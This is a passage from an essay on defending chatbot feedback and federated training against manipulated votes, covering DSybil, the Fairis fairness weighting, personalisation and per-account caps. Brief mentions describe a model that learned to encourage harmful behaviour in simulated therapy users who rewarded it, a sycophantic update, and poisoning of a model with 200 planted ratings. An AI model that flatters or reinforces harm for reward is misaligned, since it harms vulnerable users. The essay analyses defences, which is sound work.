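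Whether users with rare tastes can earn credit depends on the choice of target. If the target is the whole user base, the majority's ratings determine whether the dialect speaker was helpful, and she may never earn any. If the target is a group of people who write as she does, she can earn credit quickly, but the provider has to identify that group. The promoter could also earn credit by voting honestly on pancakes for a month, then use the credit to promote mattresses, because the limit applies to his net harm over all topics.

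*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, provides strong protection against huge numbers of fake accounts, based on the assumption that a few very active honest voters cover most of the good items. In tests on a year of data from the news site Digg, where each story had 1,239 honest voters on average, only about 12% of the system's recommendations were bad, even with up to 10 billion fake voters per story. But once a user gets enough help from voters she already trusts, the system stops increasing the trust it assigns to any voter, including honest newcomers. The assumption is also least likely to hold for rare subjects, which the most active voters may never vote on.

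### Weighting participants by fairness

*Fairis*, a proposal from August 2026, sets limits in a different way, for institutions such as banks that train a model together. Each participant k reports a score F_k between 0 and 1 for how unfairly its own model treats two groups of people. The score compares how often the model correctly identifies positive cases in each group, and 0 means no gap. The server then gives the participant this weight:

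$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j(\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

With η = 1.01 and three participants whose scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are about 50%, 40% and 10%. An attacker who makes the model more unfair loses influence, but nobody's weight falls to zero because η is greater than 1. The server also clips every update to length C, so a participant with weight ω_k can move the shared model by at most ω_k C in one round.

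In a test on Taiwanese credit data with three participants, one participant trained its model to be unfair while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The rule cut that participant's weight from a third to 19.8%. On US income data, the same rule gave mild attackers a weight slightly above a third, because the honest participants' models were even less fair. Clipping also shrank between 9% and 31% of honest participants' updates.

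The rule is still subject to the trade-off that Resnick and Sami found. It weights participants by a score instead of judging who is honest, but the proofs depend on participants reporting that score honestly. An attacker who reports 0 gets the largest possible weight. Everyone keeps some weight, but it can be very small. One attacker's weight fell to 0.5%, and an honest participant with the same score would have received the same weight.

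The method would be hard to apply to chatbot users in any case. A person with eight votes has no model of their own to score. The promoter could also recommend his mattress equally to everyone and so look perfectly fair.

### Separate and personalised models

A provider could also let each user's votes mainly shape that user's own answers. The dialect speaker would get replies in her dialect, and the blind user would get answers without tables. If the promoter voted for mattress advertisements, only he would see them. For matters of taste, this removes most of the reason to manipulate votes or suspect anyone of doing so.

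Separate models can even be fairer than a shared one. In one *Fairis* test with ten participants, separately trained models had an average fairness gap of 0.40, compared with 0.43 when the server averaged them by size. The difference is small and the results varied a lot, but it shows that sharing a model can expose participants to other people's bias.

Personalisation works less well for facts and safety. If the pharmacist's correction changes only his own answers, it helps only someone who already knew the right interval. A user who believes the wrong interval is right could train her own chatbot to agree with her. In the experiments with simulated therapy users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour mainly in the people who rewarded it, and personalisation would make that easier. A provider would still need shared rules about facts and safety, and some way to decide whose feedback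 may change them.

New users also start with nothing, so every dialect speaker would have to teach the chatbot what others had already taught it. Sharing votes within a group would help, and *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers some encouragement. It describes a protocol for deciding whom to interact with, and the protocol's guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes. But that protocol doesn't train a shared model, and a small group that shares votes is also easy to infiltrate.

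### Can limits replace flags?

The case for limiting every account's influence is strong where a false accusation would do the most damage, because limits can be applied without judging anyone's motives. They also reduce the damage from pranks, careless clicking and honest mistakes, which would be missed by looking only for malice.

But a per-account limit is only as effective as the provider's control over accounts. The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments used 200 planted ratings in one main test. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to plant that many. This makes the attack harder only if the provider stops people from opening accounts freely, which brings back the identity checks and the loss of privacy they involve. Limits also don't prevent harm that comes from large numbers of sincere votes, as in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

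The other objection is that the harm limits do is hard to notice. As with secret discounting, the five dialect speakers would have no reason to think their votes had stopped mattering. But with limits, the provider would also have no list of flagged accounts to examine.

A provider could make exceptions for particular votes instead of particular people. If someone looks up the pharmacist's dosing interval and finds that he is right, the provider can correct the model directly, whatever his allowance. Preferences can't be looked up, so finding more raters is probably the better remedy for the dialect. With fifty speakers instead of five, and the same cap of five votes each, the estimate in the earlier example rises to 0.77. An attacker would then need 39 accounts to push it back below 0.5.
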